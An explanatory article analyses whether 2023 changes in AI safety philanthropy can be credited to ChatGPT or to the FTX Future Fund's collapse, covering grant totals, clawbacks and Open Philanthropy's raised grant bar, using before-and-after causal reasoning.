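# The FTX Future Fund's collapse and the attribution of 2023 AI safety funding shifts to ChatGPT

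## Why is it hard to say what ChatGPT did to AI safety funding?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The companies that build AI systems fund some of this work, but independent researchers have depended mostly on a handful of philanthropic funders. One of the newest, the FTX Future Fund, closed in November 2022 when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later, on 30 November, and the chatbot introduced much of the public to large language models (programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it).

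During 2023, new donors began funding AI safety, the largest existing funder applied a stricter standard to its grants while planning to spend more, and some kinds of work gained money while others lost it. It is hard to say how much of this ChatGPT caused, mainly because its release came so close to the FTX Future Fund's collapse.

### What the grants pay for, and who made them

Grants for AI safety mostly pay for people's time. Technical researchers study how to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, and how to detect when it does not. Governance researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements. Grants also fund finding and training people for either kind of work. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) lists career coaching, research mentorship and university groups among the things Open Philanthropy supported for this purpose. Open Philanthropy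 records these grants under a separate programme from its AI grants, so any figure for "AI safety funding" depends on whether it includes them.

Four funders mattered most in 2022:

- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest, and drew mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.
- The Future Fund was the grantmaking programme of the FTX Foundation, whose money came mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.
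- The Survival and Flourishing Fund organised advisers who recommended grants, chiefly from the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations from many people and made mostly modest grants to individuals and small projects.

None of the four gave to AI safety alone. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022 (Berger, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*), but that sum also covers malaria, farm animals and housing policy. The Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and its areas of interest included pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers as well as AI (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund*).

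The two big funders, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, supported similar work. A reader of the Future Fund's launch announcement asked what it would add, given how far its areas overlapped with Open Philanthropy's. Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, replied that the work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and the worldview behind it very similar, but that the open calls for proposals and regranting were new. Regranting means giving money to other people who then choose the final recipients. So when the Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy was the obvious place for its grantees to turn, and it could not ignore the closure.

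### February 2022 to December 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | The FTX Foundation launches the Future Fund |
| 10 November 2022 | The Future Fund's team resigns |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| By 13 November 2022 | Open Philanthropy announces that it will raise its funding bar, and pauses most new longtermist commitments |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
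| About the end of December 2022 | Open Philanthropy's pause stops applying in practice |
| 30 January 2023 | Open Philanthropy announces that the pause is over |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a markedly more capable model |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, publishes a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| July 2023 | Alexander Berger becomes Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive |
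| Autumn 2023 | Open Philanthropy announces a large hiring round for its catastrophic-risk teams |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit |

The Future Fund's team resigned on a Thursday, Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In their parting statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. Until 2023, Open Philanthropy used "longtermist" for its grants on AI risk, on biosecurity and on building the community that works on both; it has since called them "global catastrophic risks". A funding bar is the lowest expected value for money at which a funder will make a grant.

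Open Philanthropy announced its pause, and its intention to raise the bar, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have caused either. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) announced the end of the pause on 30 January, about a month after it had stopped applying. Open Philanthropy's staff were therefore deciding where to set the new bar during the same weeks in which ChatGPT was becoming famous. The FTX collapse came only 19 days before ChatGPT's release, which leaves little time in which to observe its effect alone.

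### Comparing before with after

The simple claim is that capability releases (public launches of much more capable AI models, here mainly ChatGPT and GPT-4) caused the funding changes of 2023. This is reasonable, because a donor who sees a striking product might decide that powerful AI is closer than he had thought. A politician might also take up the subject, which would make policy grants more likely to achieve something. Berger describes both effects. He writes that the rapid advances raised his estimate of how much AI would transform the world, and he cites the new legislation and government institutes as evidence that more could now be done about the risks.

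The usual way to test whether ChatGPT changed AI safety funding is to compare funding in 2022 with funding in 2023 and credit ChatGPT with the difference. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), the standard text on such comparisons, writes this design as O₁ X O₂ (an observation, the supposed cause, then a second observation) and includes it as a "bad example". Its first objection, which it calls "history", is that other events also happen between the two observations, and any of them may have caused the change. It gives the example of a 1940 classroom study that measured how reading Nazi propaganda affected students' attitudes. France fell while the students were reading, and the news seemed a likelier cause of the change in their attitudes than the propaganda.

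Campbell and Stanley add that history, meaning other events that occur between the observations, becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the gap between them. A chemist can run an isolated experiment in an hour, but a comparison of annual funding totals covers two years. The field is also small, and the handful of people who make most of its funding decisions all read the same news.

Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, applied the argument to public policy. Connecticut began a severe crackdown on speeding after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 that year to 284 in 1956, and the governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that 1956 might have been a dry year, or more drivers might have bought seat belts. He also placed the two figures in a longer series, where the fall looked much less remarkable because deaths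 had fluctuated from year to year before the crackdown. Since the governor had acted after an exceptionally bad year, some improvement was likely whatever he did. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown had done some good, but he objected to the governor crediting it with the whole difference.

Campbell held that a rival explanation counts against a result only if it is plausible. The FTX collapse is clearly plausible, because the people who made the funding decisions cite it. Berger names three things that had strongly affected Open Philanthropy over the two years: a fall in its available assets, the end of the Future Fund, and the surge of interest in AI. The assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because of the price of Meta shares, and then recovered about half of what they had lost. Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on catastrophic risks had also grown more than sevenfold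 between 2019 and 2022, so some further growth in 2023 would have been unsurprising even without ChatGPT. And 2022 is an unusual baseline, since it was the only year in which the Future Fund made grants.

A little notation shows how much a before-and-after comparison lumps together. Let F(c, x) be the money that AI safety would have received in 2023, where c is 1 if OpenAI releases ChatGPT and 0 if it does not, and x is 1 if FTX collapses and 0 if it survives. Let B be the money it received in 2022. The observed change is then

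F(1,1) − B = [F(1,1) − F(0,1)] + [F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + [F(0,0) − B].

The first bracket is what ChatGPT added given that FTX had collapsed, which is what the simple claim is about. The second is the effect of the collapse without ChatGPT, and the third is everything else, including the existing trend and the price of Meta shares. Only F(1,1) and B describe what happened, so all three brackets are unknown, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. An analyst who credits the whole change to ChatGPT in effect assumes that the last two brackets sum to zero.

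FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release both happened in November 2022, so even monthly funding data cannot separate their effects. Weekly data would not help much either, because a grant takes weeks or months to go from application to decision to payment. A grant announced in March 2023 may fund a proposal written before either event.

### Confounders and history threats

People who notice this problem usually say that the FTX collapse "confounds" the effect of ChatGPT, but the word has a stricter meaning that does not quite fit. In the simplest case, a confounder causes both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither affects the other. *On the Definition of a Confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) gives a more exacting definition. It rejects the traditional idea of a variable that precedes the supposed cause and is associated with both it and the outcome,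 because adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none. Instead, it defines a confounder as a variable that precedes the supposed cause and belongs to some set of variables that removes the bias when the analyst holds them all fixed, but no longer does so if the analyst drops any of them.

FTX's collapse coincided with ChatGPT's release but did not cause it. This makes the collapse a history threat, which Fraenkel and Wallen's *How to Design and Evaluate Research in Education* defines as the possibility that results are due to an event outside the intervention under study. Progress in AI research is a better candidate for a confounder in the strict sense. Language models had been improving for years before November 2022. That progress made ChatGPT possible, and it could also have persuaded well-informed funders to give more, with or without a popular product. Berger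 reports that some of his colleagues had already assumed a high probability of such breakthroughs and were less surprised than he was. To the extent that funders of this kind gave more in 2023, ChatGPT may have accompanied the change without causing it.

Researchers use the vocabulary loosely. Campbell and Stanley themselves list history among the variables whose effects may be "confounded with" that of the treatment, and *Strengthening tobacco control research* calls other policies in force during the same period possible confounders of the policy under study. The looser noun "confound" covers both cases, meaning any other cause that could have produced the change.

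The usual way to deal with a confounder is to compare cases that share it but differ in the supposed cause. Here that would mean comparing months after the FTX collapse with and without ChatGPT, but no full month passed between the collapse and ChatGPT's release. Another remedy is to check whether the effect recurs when the supposed cause is repeated. *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* explains that, in experiments that introduce a treatment at staggered times, a single coincidence cannot explain effects that appear at well-separated dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT only once. GPT-4 followed 104 days later, but by then donors had already seen ChatGPT, and they were still dealing with the aftermath of FTX. These problems do not settle whether comparing differently affected groups of grants would work better.

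The tobacco researchers also point out that when policies overlap, one may change the effect of another. The Future Fund's collapse may have changed ChatGPT's effect in this way. It left promising projects without money, so a donor alarmed by ChatGPT in early 2023 would have found better uses for a donation than the same donor a year before, and might have given more. If so, the two events jointly caused part of the change in funding, and any division of that part between them would be arbitrary.

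### Three outcomes

"AI safety funding changed" can mean that the total changed, that donors divided their money differently between causes, or that they paid for different kinds of AI safety work. FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release bear on each of these differently, so evidence about one kind of change is little help in understanding the others.

The FTX collapse and ChatGPT probably pushed total AI safety funding in opposite directions. The collapse removed a funder, while ChatGPT, if it had any effect, brought money in. Suppose, with invented figures, that the collapse took away $50 million a year and ChatGPT attracted $50 million. The total would not change, and a before-and-after comparison would miss ChatGPT's large effect. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not "increased much yet" in 2023. That is equally consistent with ChatGPT having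 changed nothing and with new interest in AI having offset a higher bar for grants.

Open Philanthropy splits its money between reducing catastrophic risks and improving global health and wellbeing, and it began an internal review of that split at the end of 2022. Berger counts both the loss of the Future Fund and the new prominence of AI as considerations that, on balance, favoured catastrophic risks. Because both pushed in the same direction, anyone who looks at only one of them will tend to overstate its effect on the split.

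The kind of work funded is a somewhat better guide, because the two events would sometimes have led to different grants. In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks, or standardised tests, of AI agents built on large language models, and for studies forecasting the effects of such models. Berger said the purpose was to understand the "onslaught" of new models, and it is hard to see how FTX's bankruptcy would have prompted that call. In the same year another Open Philanthropy team sought applications from former Future Fund grantees, which ChatGPT gave it no reason to do. Most grants cannot be so easily linked to one event. Either event could have contributed to a decision to fund a safety researcher's salary in the summer of 2023, and the grant record will seldom show which did.

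## How much AI safety money was lost when the FTX Future Fund closed?

When the Future Fund closed, it had paid some of its grants and promised others that it never paid. Other funders had also expected it to give far more in later years. Any of these sums could reasonably count as the money AI safety lost, but they range from a few million dollars to several billion, so a claim about "the FTX loss" means little without specifying which sum.

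Grantees who kept the money they had already received lost nothing, but the total paid shows how fast the Future Fund was giving before it stopped. Some grantees later had to return money, which was a real loss.

### What the Future Fund gave

In June 2022, about four months after its launch, the Future Fund reported that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of them but only about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. Another $34 million went to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a donation or a career. This included about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Because many AI safety researchers and donors came from the movement, a broad definition of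 AI safety funding would include part of the $34 million.

The $132 million is the value of grants the fund had made. The update does not separate money already paid to grantees from money still to be sent, so the fund had paid out at most $132 million.

The fund chose its grants in three ways. It invited the public to apply in an open call, it gave budgets to outside "regrantors", and its own staff picked some projects directly. AI's share differed a great deal between them:

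| How the fund chose the grant | All areas | AI | AI's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million | 35% |
| Open call | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million | 7% |
| Total | 262 grants, $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million | 15% |

(The fund rounded its figures, which is why the AI amounts add up to slightly more than the total.)

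The open call ran for three weeks from the launch. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 4% of them, though it accepted a much higher share of proposals squarely within its areas of interest. It was disappointed with the results because it had hoped to attract company founders from outside its usual circles, but most of the applications it liked came from effective altruists or people already working in the field. It had no plans to run another open call in the following months.

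The fund's staff were more pleased with regranting. The program began with 20 regrantors in late February and had more than 100 by early April, each with a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors recommended promising people and projects. The staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. They thought that most of these grants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have heard of.

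Four in five of the fund's AI grants came through regrantors, and most of them were small. The largest regrant was $5 million for Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. If the fund counted that grant under AI, as seems likely, the other 59 AI regrants totaled about $6 million and averaged roughly $100,000. They included salaries for individual alignment researchers (Thomas Kwa received $37,500, and Andi Peng $42,600 for salary and computing) and up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students. The fund also made more than 20 grants of between $3,000 and $20,000 to university students for summer research, mainly in AI safety. One of the larger grants from the open call was $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, and his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory.

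The Future Fund had expected the best of its staff-led grants to find funding elsewhere anyway, and its experience generally matched that. A student whom a regrantor had found a few weeks earlier couldn't count on doing the same. The Long-Term Future Fund did make grants of that kind, but it had much less money. So the AI grants that were hardest to replace were probably among the smallest, and the amount of money lost is a poor guide to how much work was lost.

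The closure could also affect grantees who had never taken FTX's money. In the discussion beneath Beckstead and colleagues' resignation statement, a commenter asked why Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had accepted a Future Fund grant despite doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Part of the reply from Lightcone's side was that taking his money would leave Open Philanthropy and other funders with more to spend on better uses. If that reasoning was sound, the fund's closure would leave Lightcone and similar organisations competing with everyone else for the remaining funders' money.

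The June figures leave out the fund's last five months. An outside estimate based on the fund's grants database matches the fund's own figure of about $20 million for AI safety from February to June, and puts the total from February to August at about $32 million. The estimate stops at 1 August because grantees had to return many of the donations made in the three months before the bankruptcy.

The jump from $20 million to $32 million is large. According to Fortune (2022), the fund said it had awarded $160 million across all areas by 1 September, only $28 million more than in June. If the $32 million estimate is right, AI received more than 40% of the new money, compared with 15% of the earlier money. That is possible, since one large grant would account for much of the increase, but the estimate may also have counted some grants as AI safety that the fund had categorized differently. A range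 of $20 million to $32 million is therefore safer than either figure alone.

### Promises the fund did not keep

The fund's own statements suggest that the September figure of $160 million was a running total of everything it had awarded since February, including grants it had paid months before FTX failed, and not the amount it promised and failed to pay. In June it had made grants worth $132 million and expected to make about $25 million more soon, for a total of $157 million.

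Beckstead and colleagues warned that many commitments would go unpaid but gave no amount. *Future Fund*, an EA Forum encyclopaedia entry, puts the grants made during the fund's existence at around $100 million. The $60 million difference between that figure and $160 million cannot be taken as the unpaid amount, because $100 million is less than the fund had already reported in June. The entry cites the fund's public list of grants, which may have been incomplete.

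Grants go unpaid mainly because funders often pay them in instalments. Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, had promised the news organisation ProPublica money in instalments, and Fortune reported that those due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold within days of the bankruptcy. A Future Fund grantee with a two-year grant would have been in the same position, and might already have hired someone in the expectation of being paid. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some researchers at leading universities never received the money they had been promised.

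The fund's unpaid AI safety commitments probably totaled between a few million dollars and the low tens of millions, though no published figure confirms this. If the fund had awarded about $32 million by August and had paid a good part of it, the unpaid remainder was less than $32 million unless the fund made a great many new commitments in its last three months.

This sum should exclude the regranting budgets. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors to use by the autumn, but by mid-June they had used $31 million, and more than half of them had made no grants. The fund was willing to spend the remainder but had not promised it to any grantee.

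### Clawbacks

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's recovery of money that the company paid out before it went bankrupt. The estate is whatever the company still owns, and its managers collect as much as they can for the company's creditors, who in this case were mostly FTX's customers. Grantees could therefore have to repay grants they had already received and perhaps already spent.

Grantees heard most about a 90-day time limit. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* explains that American law allows a company to demand the return of payments made in the 90 days before its bankruptcy filing, a period that began on 13 August 2022 for FTX. But that rule deals chiefly with payments that favour one creditor over the others. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code covers "fraudulent transfers" and reaches back two years. A transfer can qualify even if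 the recipient did nothing wrong, as long as the company was insolvent and received nothing of reasonably equivalent value in return, which is more or less the case with a donation. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so every grant it made fell within the two years.

In early February 2023, FTX asked people who had received its payments to return them by the end of the month. The Deep Dive notes that this message did not mention the Future Fund or its grantees, and that no grantee had yet received a formal demand letter. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems honest and controllable, had already said at the end of 2022 that it planned to return $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. Legal Dive quotes the center's explanation that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors."

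The estate went after the largest donations first. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the findings of an independent examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in March 2024. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and worked down from the largest until they judged that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. This order made sense if FTX's other donations resembled the Future Fund's. In June 2022, 41 grants of at least $500,000 made up $109 million of the fund's total, while its 119 grants of less than $50,000 came to only $2 million. However, Open Philanthropy knew of many people with grants of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

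Effective Ventures made one of the biggest repayments. It was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and several other projects, some of which recruited people into AI safety. In late 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its British and American charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. Part of that apparently came from other donors who had agreed to let their gifts go towards the settlement, so the repayment may also have used up money that had never belonged to FTX. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX money after settlement talks.

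The Center for AI Safety had received more than most AI safety groups. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the organisation over at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to it in 2022. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reports that the payments were made between May and September and that, according to FTX, the group had not responded to requests to account for them voluntarily. The subpoena would compel the organisation to hand over information but would not establish that it owes anything.

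The FTX estate sued Lightcone to recover money under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) records the suit, filed on 13 May 2024 against the FTX Foundation, Lightcone and a related company, and the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity through which Lightcone received its donations. Lightcone says it had received about $4 million and had spent almost all of it on the agreed work before FTX failed, so any large repayment would have had to come from other people's donations.

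The estate had two years, until November 2024, to file claims against grantees, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that it does not appear to have sought an extension. After that date, a grantee was safe unless the estate had already sued it or it had signed an agreement to suspend the time limit. Until then, a cautious organisation had reason not to spend its FTX money. That money appears as paid in any table of grants, though it may have funded no work during 2023.

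The $32 million excludes only the grants made after 1 August, so it includes some money that grantees returned and probably leaves out some that they kept. Effective Ventures gave back money from the whole of 2022, and the estate's enquiries about the Center for AI Safety went back to May. Some people who received small grants in September or October probably kept them. Nobody has published a total for AI safety clawbacks alone. The examiner's figure of $70 million covers every cause that FTX supported, and if it includes Effective Ventures' repayment, that repayment makes up more than a third of the total.

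### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest payment to an organisation concerned with AI safety was a $500 million investment in Anthropic, which builds large AI models and also researches how to make them safe. FTX invested in 2021, before the Future Fund existed. The investment was about three times everything the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022, so a total that includes it is a poor measure of grants.

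FTX received shares in return for its money, and Legal Dive reports that they were still on its balance sheet when it went bankrupt. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the estate asked the court to approve a procedure for selling them at what it called "the most optimal and appropriate time". The estate sold about two-thirds of them for $884 million, according to a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). At that price the whole holding would have been worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX paid.

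Anthropic kept the $500 million, and the bankruptcy only changed who owned the shares. No AI safety work stopped for lack of that money. If anything, the AI boom helped FTX's customers by raising the price of the shares, which the estate could sell. The estate still sued Lightcone, a grantee, in the same year that it sold them.

The Future Fund's own $132 million total includes some investments as well as grants, among them $10 million in HelixNano, a vaccine company, and $1 million in Manifold Markets, a forecasting website. A strict count of grants would also exclude these, but neither was an AI safety project, so the $20 million for AI would hardly change.

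### What others had expected

Bankman-Fried was thought to be worth many billions of dollars, and the Future Fund had said it might give away as much as $1 billion in its first year. Berger writes that Open Philanthropy had predicted, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all the money that would ever be available for this work by more than half, which was one reason it increased its own giving to the work. It had therefore expected more money from the Future Fund than from all other sources combined, including its own donors.

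Berger's figure covers pandemics and other dangers as well as AI, and he gives no timetable for it. "Tens of billions" means at least $20 billion. If AI had kept its June 2022 share of 15%, it would have received at least $3 billion, over 90 times the estimate of $32 million for February to August.

The larger number is doubtful because it is a forecast of what Bankman-Fried would do with his fortune over several decades, and much of that fortune turned out to be illusory or to belong to FTX's customers. Even if FTX had survived, he might have lost his money some other way or lost interest. No grantee ever had a claim to the money. Yet the forecast affected decisions while people believed it. A funder who expects billions to arrive later has less reason to save its own money for the same causes, and a student is more likely to train for a field that seems certain to be well funded.

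For AI safety's 2023 budget, the relevant loss is about $75 million, which is what the Future Fund would have given the field in a full year at its pace from February to August 2022. That estimate is probably too high, because the open call was a single burst that the fund did not intend to repeat soon, but it would be too low if the fund had grown towards its $1 billion. A new donor could have replaced $75 million a year, and Open Philanthropy could have covered much of it alone. Neither could have replaced $3 billion. The donors of 2023 therefore plausibly made up for what the Future Fund was actually giving, but not for what Open Philanthropy had expected it to give.

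## How and why did Open Philanthropy raise its grant bar?

Open Philanthropy raised its bar because it expected more requests for money at a time when it had less to give. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, announced the change on 10 November 2022, less than four hours before Beckstead and colleagues published *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. Part of his reasoning in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) depended on whether the Future Fund would close, which was not yet certain. If the FTX Foundation stopped funding longtermist projects, Open Philanthropy would have more projects to choose between and would have to fund a smaller share of them.

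He gave two other reasons why the bar had to rise. Open Philanthropy's capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta shares had fallen. The longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's rate of spending were also growing, and he expected both to keep growing. Open Philanthropy would therefore probably have raised its bar somewhat even if FTX had survived.

Karnofsky did not yet know how far the bar would rise, or whether that would mean cutting support for many projects or only a few. Open Philanthropy had no precise definition of the bar at the time. Its grantmakers worked from general guidance about which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject.

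Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out new guidance. It kept honouring existing commitments and gave its core grantees the money they needed to avoid damaging disruption. It also made some urgent grants, especially small ones, when they seemed very likely to clear whatever bar it chose. Applications stayed open, but staff mostly stopped evaluating them. Karnofsky expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month and then to fund them within three months.

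The pause probably lowered Open Philanthropy's 2022 total a little and raised its 2023 total by a similar amount, because a grant it would normally have approved in December 2022 might instead appear in its records for February 2023. This shift would look like an increase after ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT didn't cause it.

### The case for spending more

Some readers disagreed with Open Philanthropy's reaction. In a reply to Karnofsky, a commenter named Jakob argued that it should instead increase its longtermist spending substantially for about a year. He recalled that Open Philanthropy had often said it lacked good projects that were ready to start, and pointed out that there were now projects already running that people it trusted had vetted. He also wanted it to act as an "insurer of last resort", because founders who lost their funding overnight might leave the field, and people considering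 ambitious projects would notice how the community had treated those founders.

James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had vetted its projects against a lower standard because money was plentiful at the time. He also doubted the value of temporary support, since technology shares were down, a recession was likely, and some of the projects might never find another funder. He preferred three-month exit grants to help people move on to other work. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought they were both right, because there were more good projects to fund but the smaller total funding still called for a higher bar.

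Jakob wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more in total, while Ozden wanted it to be choosier, so they were partly arguing about different things. A funder can do both if enough good projects come to it. The next day, Jakob agreed that the bar should rise somewhat. He suggested asking the former Future Fund staff which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, so that their earlier judgements would not be wasted.

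A commenter named Denkenberger argued that if effective altruism was going to produce more billionaires, it could justify spending at the 2022 rate or faster. Jakob agreed, at least under some models, that a funder that expects to lower its bar later should lower it now, because otherwise it will reject better projects today than the ones it accepts in a few years. This argument holds if the forecast of future donations is sound, but Open Philanthropy had just been badly wrong about how much one billionaire would give.

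### Emergency applications

During the pause, Open Philanthropy opened a separate call for people and organisations affected by the Future Fund's collapse. It said it would consider grantees who had never received their money, grantees who wanted to set aside what they had received so they could return it, and anyone else whose funding the collapse had disrupted. The work had to fall within its longtermist areas.

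Open Philanthropy said in the call that it would judge the applications by the same standard as any others, with some weight given to stability and continuity, rather than take over the Future Fund's promises. It warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of them because it was about to raise its bar. It would not guarantee to cover clawbacks, although one reader suggested this. Another reader pointed out that such a guarantee could backfire, since people are more likely to sue, and less willing to settle cheaply, when they know that an insurer will pay.

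Bastian Stern wrote that other large donors could either contribute to Open Philanthropy's effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission. He recognised that contributions to the effort would in effect replace Open Philanthropy's money rather than add to it.

Open Philanthropy records $753,162 in grants to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. It lists its other grants from the call separately, including those to organisations. One of these gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise, meaning how they perform on data they were not trained on. Grants from the call therefore came to at least $1.1 million. This total does not show how much Open Philanthropy replaced of the roughly $75 million a year that the Future Fund might have given to AI safety. Some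 former Future Fund grantees may also have applied through Open Philanthropy's ordinary programmes.

### The fall in Open Philanthropy's assets

Open Philanthropy was already short of money before FTX collapsed. Berger writes that the stock market's decline made it change its plans midway through 2022. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, but it gave them $350 million. It also raised its bar for global health and wellbeing, by roughly a factor of two according to Berger's later review. The Future Fund had supported very little of that work, so a fall in assets was evidently enough to raise a bar even without FTX's collapse.

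Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, and its losses were separate from the exchange's. Its assets fell by about half during 2022, then recovered to about three-quarters of their end-of-2021 level by March 2024. A funder that spends a fixed share of its capital each year must halve its budget when its capital halves, whatever happens to other funders.

The loss probably mattered less for longtermist grants than for global health. Berger explains that a shortage of good opportunities had historically limited Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending more than a shortage of money had. That had begun to change by 2022, as the fields matured and could use more money. Losing half its assets at that point forced Open Philanthropy to make choices it had previously been able to avoid.

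Open Philanthropy's grant to help pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, is also direct evidence that the Future Fund affected the bar. Berger writes that the request came when FTX was making huge commitments, which made money seem more abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar. He adds that the grant would not have cleared the new bar. So some of the increase after November 2022 only reversed a decrease that FTX had caused, and a comparison that starts in early 2022 uses an unusually low bar as its baseline.

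Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar after its assets had partly recovered, which suggests that the fall in assets was not the main reason for raising it. This evidence is weak because the assets were still about a quarter below their peak and the number of good projects had kept growing.

### Ranking the old grants

To decide on the new bar, Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX's funders. Karnofsky says that one grant should rank above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Each team's head ranked the team's grants, using both rough estimates of impact and intuition. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team heads.

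They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately. The first $1 million for a project might pay for its most important work and rank near the top, while the next $1 million might rank much lower. A higher bar could therefore reduce a grant or rule it out entirely.

Karnofsky and his colleagues divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They worked out what it would have cost to fund everything down to each tier, compared that with what they could afford, and decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Grants in tier 5 would qualify only under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate and not committing Open Philanthropy to indefinite support. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and acknowledged that the final choice rested heavily on intuition.

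His post gave the results as shares of the money that Open Philanthropy had granted, leaving out FTX's grants. Haydn Belfield, who commented on it, searched Open Philanthropy's public database and found 142 longtermist grants since the beginning of July 2021, worth about $235 million. Applying Karnofsky's percentages to that total gives a rough idea of the amounts:

| Standard | Share of past grant money that would have qualified | Approximate amount |
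|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better (fund) | 40% | $94 million |
| Tier 5 or better (fund under some conditions) | 70% | $165 million |
| Karnofsky's point estimate for the new bar | 55% | $129 million |

By this estimate, about $106 million of the earlier grants would not have met the new bar. They had met the standard that applied when Open Philanthropy made them, and Karnofsky did not consider them bad grants. In Belfield's summary, a new project now had to be better than the average longtermist grant of the previous 18 months.

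The percentages are shares of grant money, not applicants' chances of success, and a few big grants account for much of the money. The ten largest in Belfield's list came to $129 million, more than half the total. Moving the largest, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, across the line would change the result by 17 percentage points. The share of applicants who would have lost their funding might therefore be much higher or lower than 45%.

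The published percentages combine AI with biosecurity and community building, although five of the ten largest grants, worth about $87 million, were for AI. If AI grants ranked unusually well, much less than 45% of earlier AI safety grants may have fallen below the higher bar.

The Long-Term Future Fund also raised its bar at the end of 2022, citing a fall in the total money available for such work. Its new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Two funders raising their bars at once is some evidence of a shortage across the field, but it is limited because the funders were not independent. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022.

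### Why the tiers stayed private

Readers asked Karnofsky to publish the list. A commenter connected with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, wrote that people planning global health projects could find out fairly precisely what funders wanted. People planning longtermist projects could see which grants Open Philanthropy had made, but not whether it had made them because of the idea or because it trusted the people. With access to the tiers, founders could design better proposals, other donors could look for good projects that Open Philanthropy had undervalued, and critics could check its reasoning.

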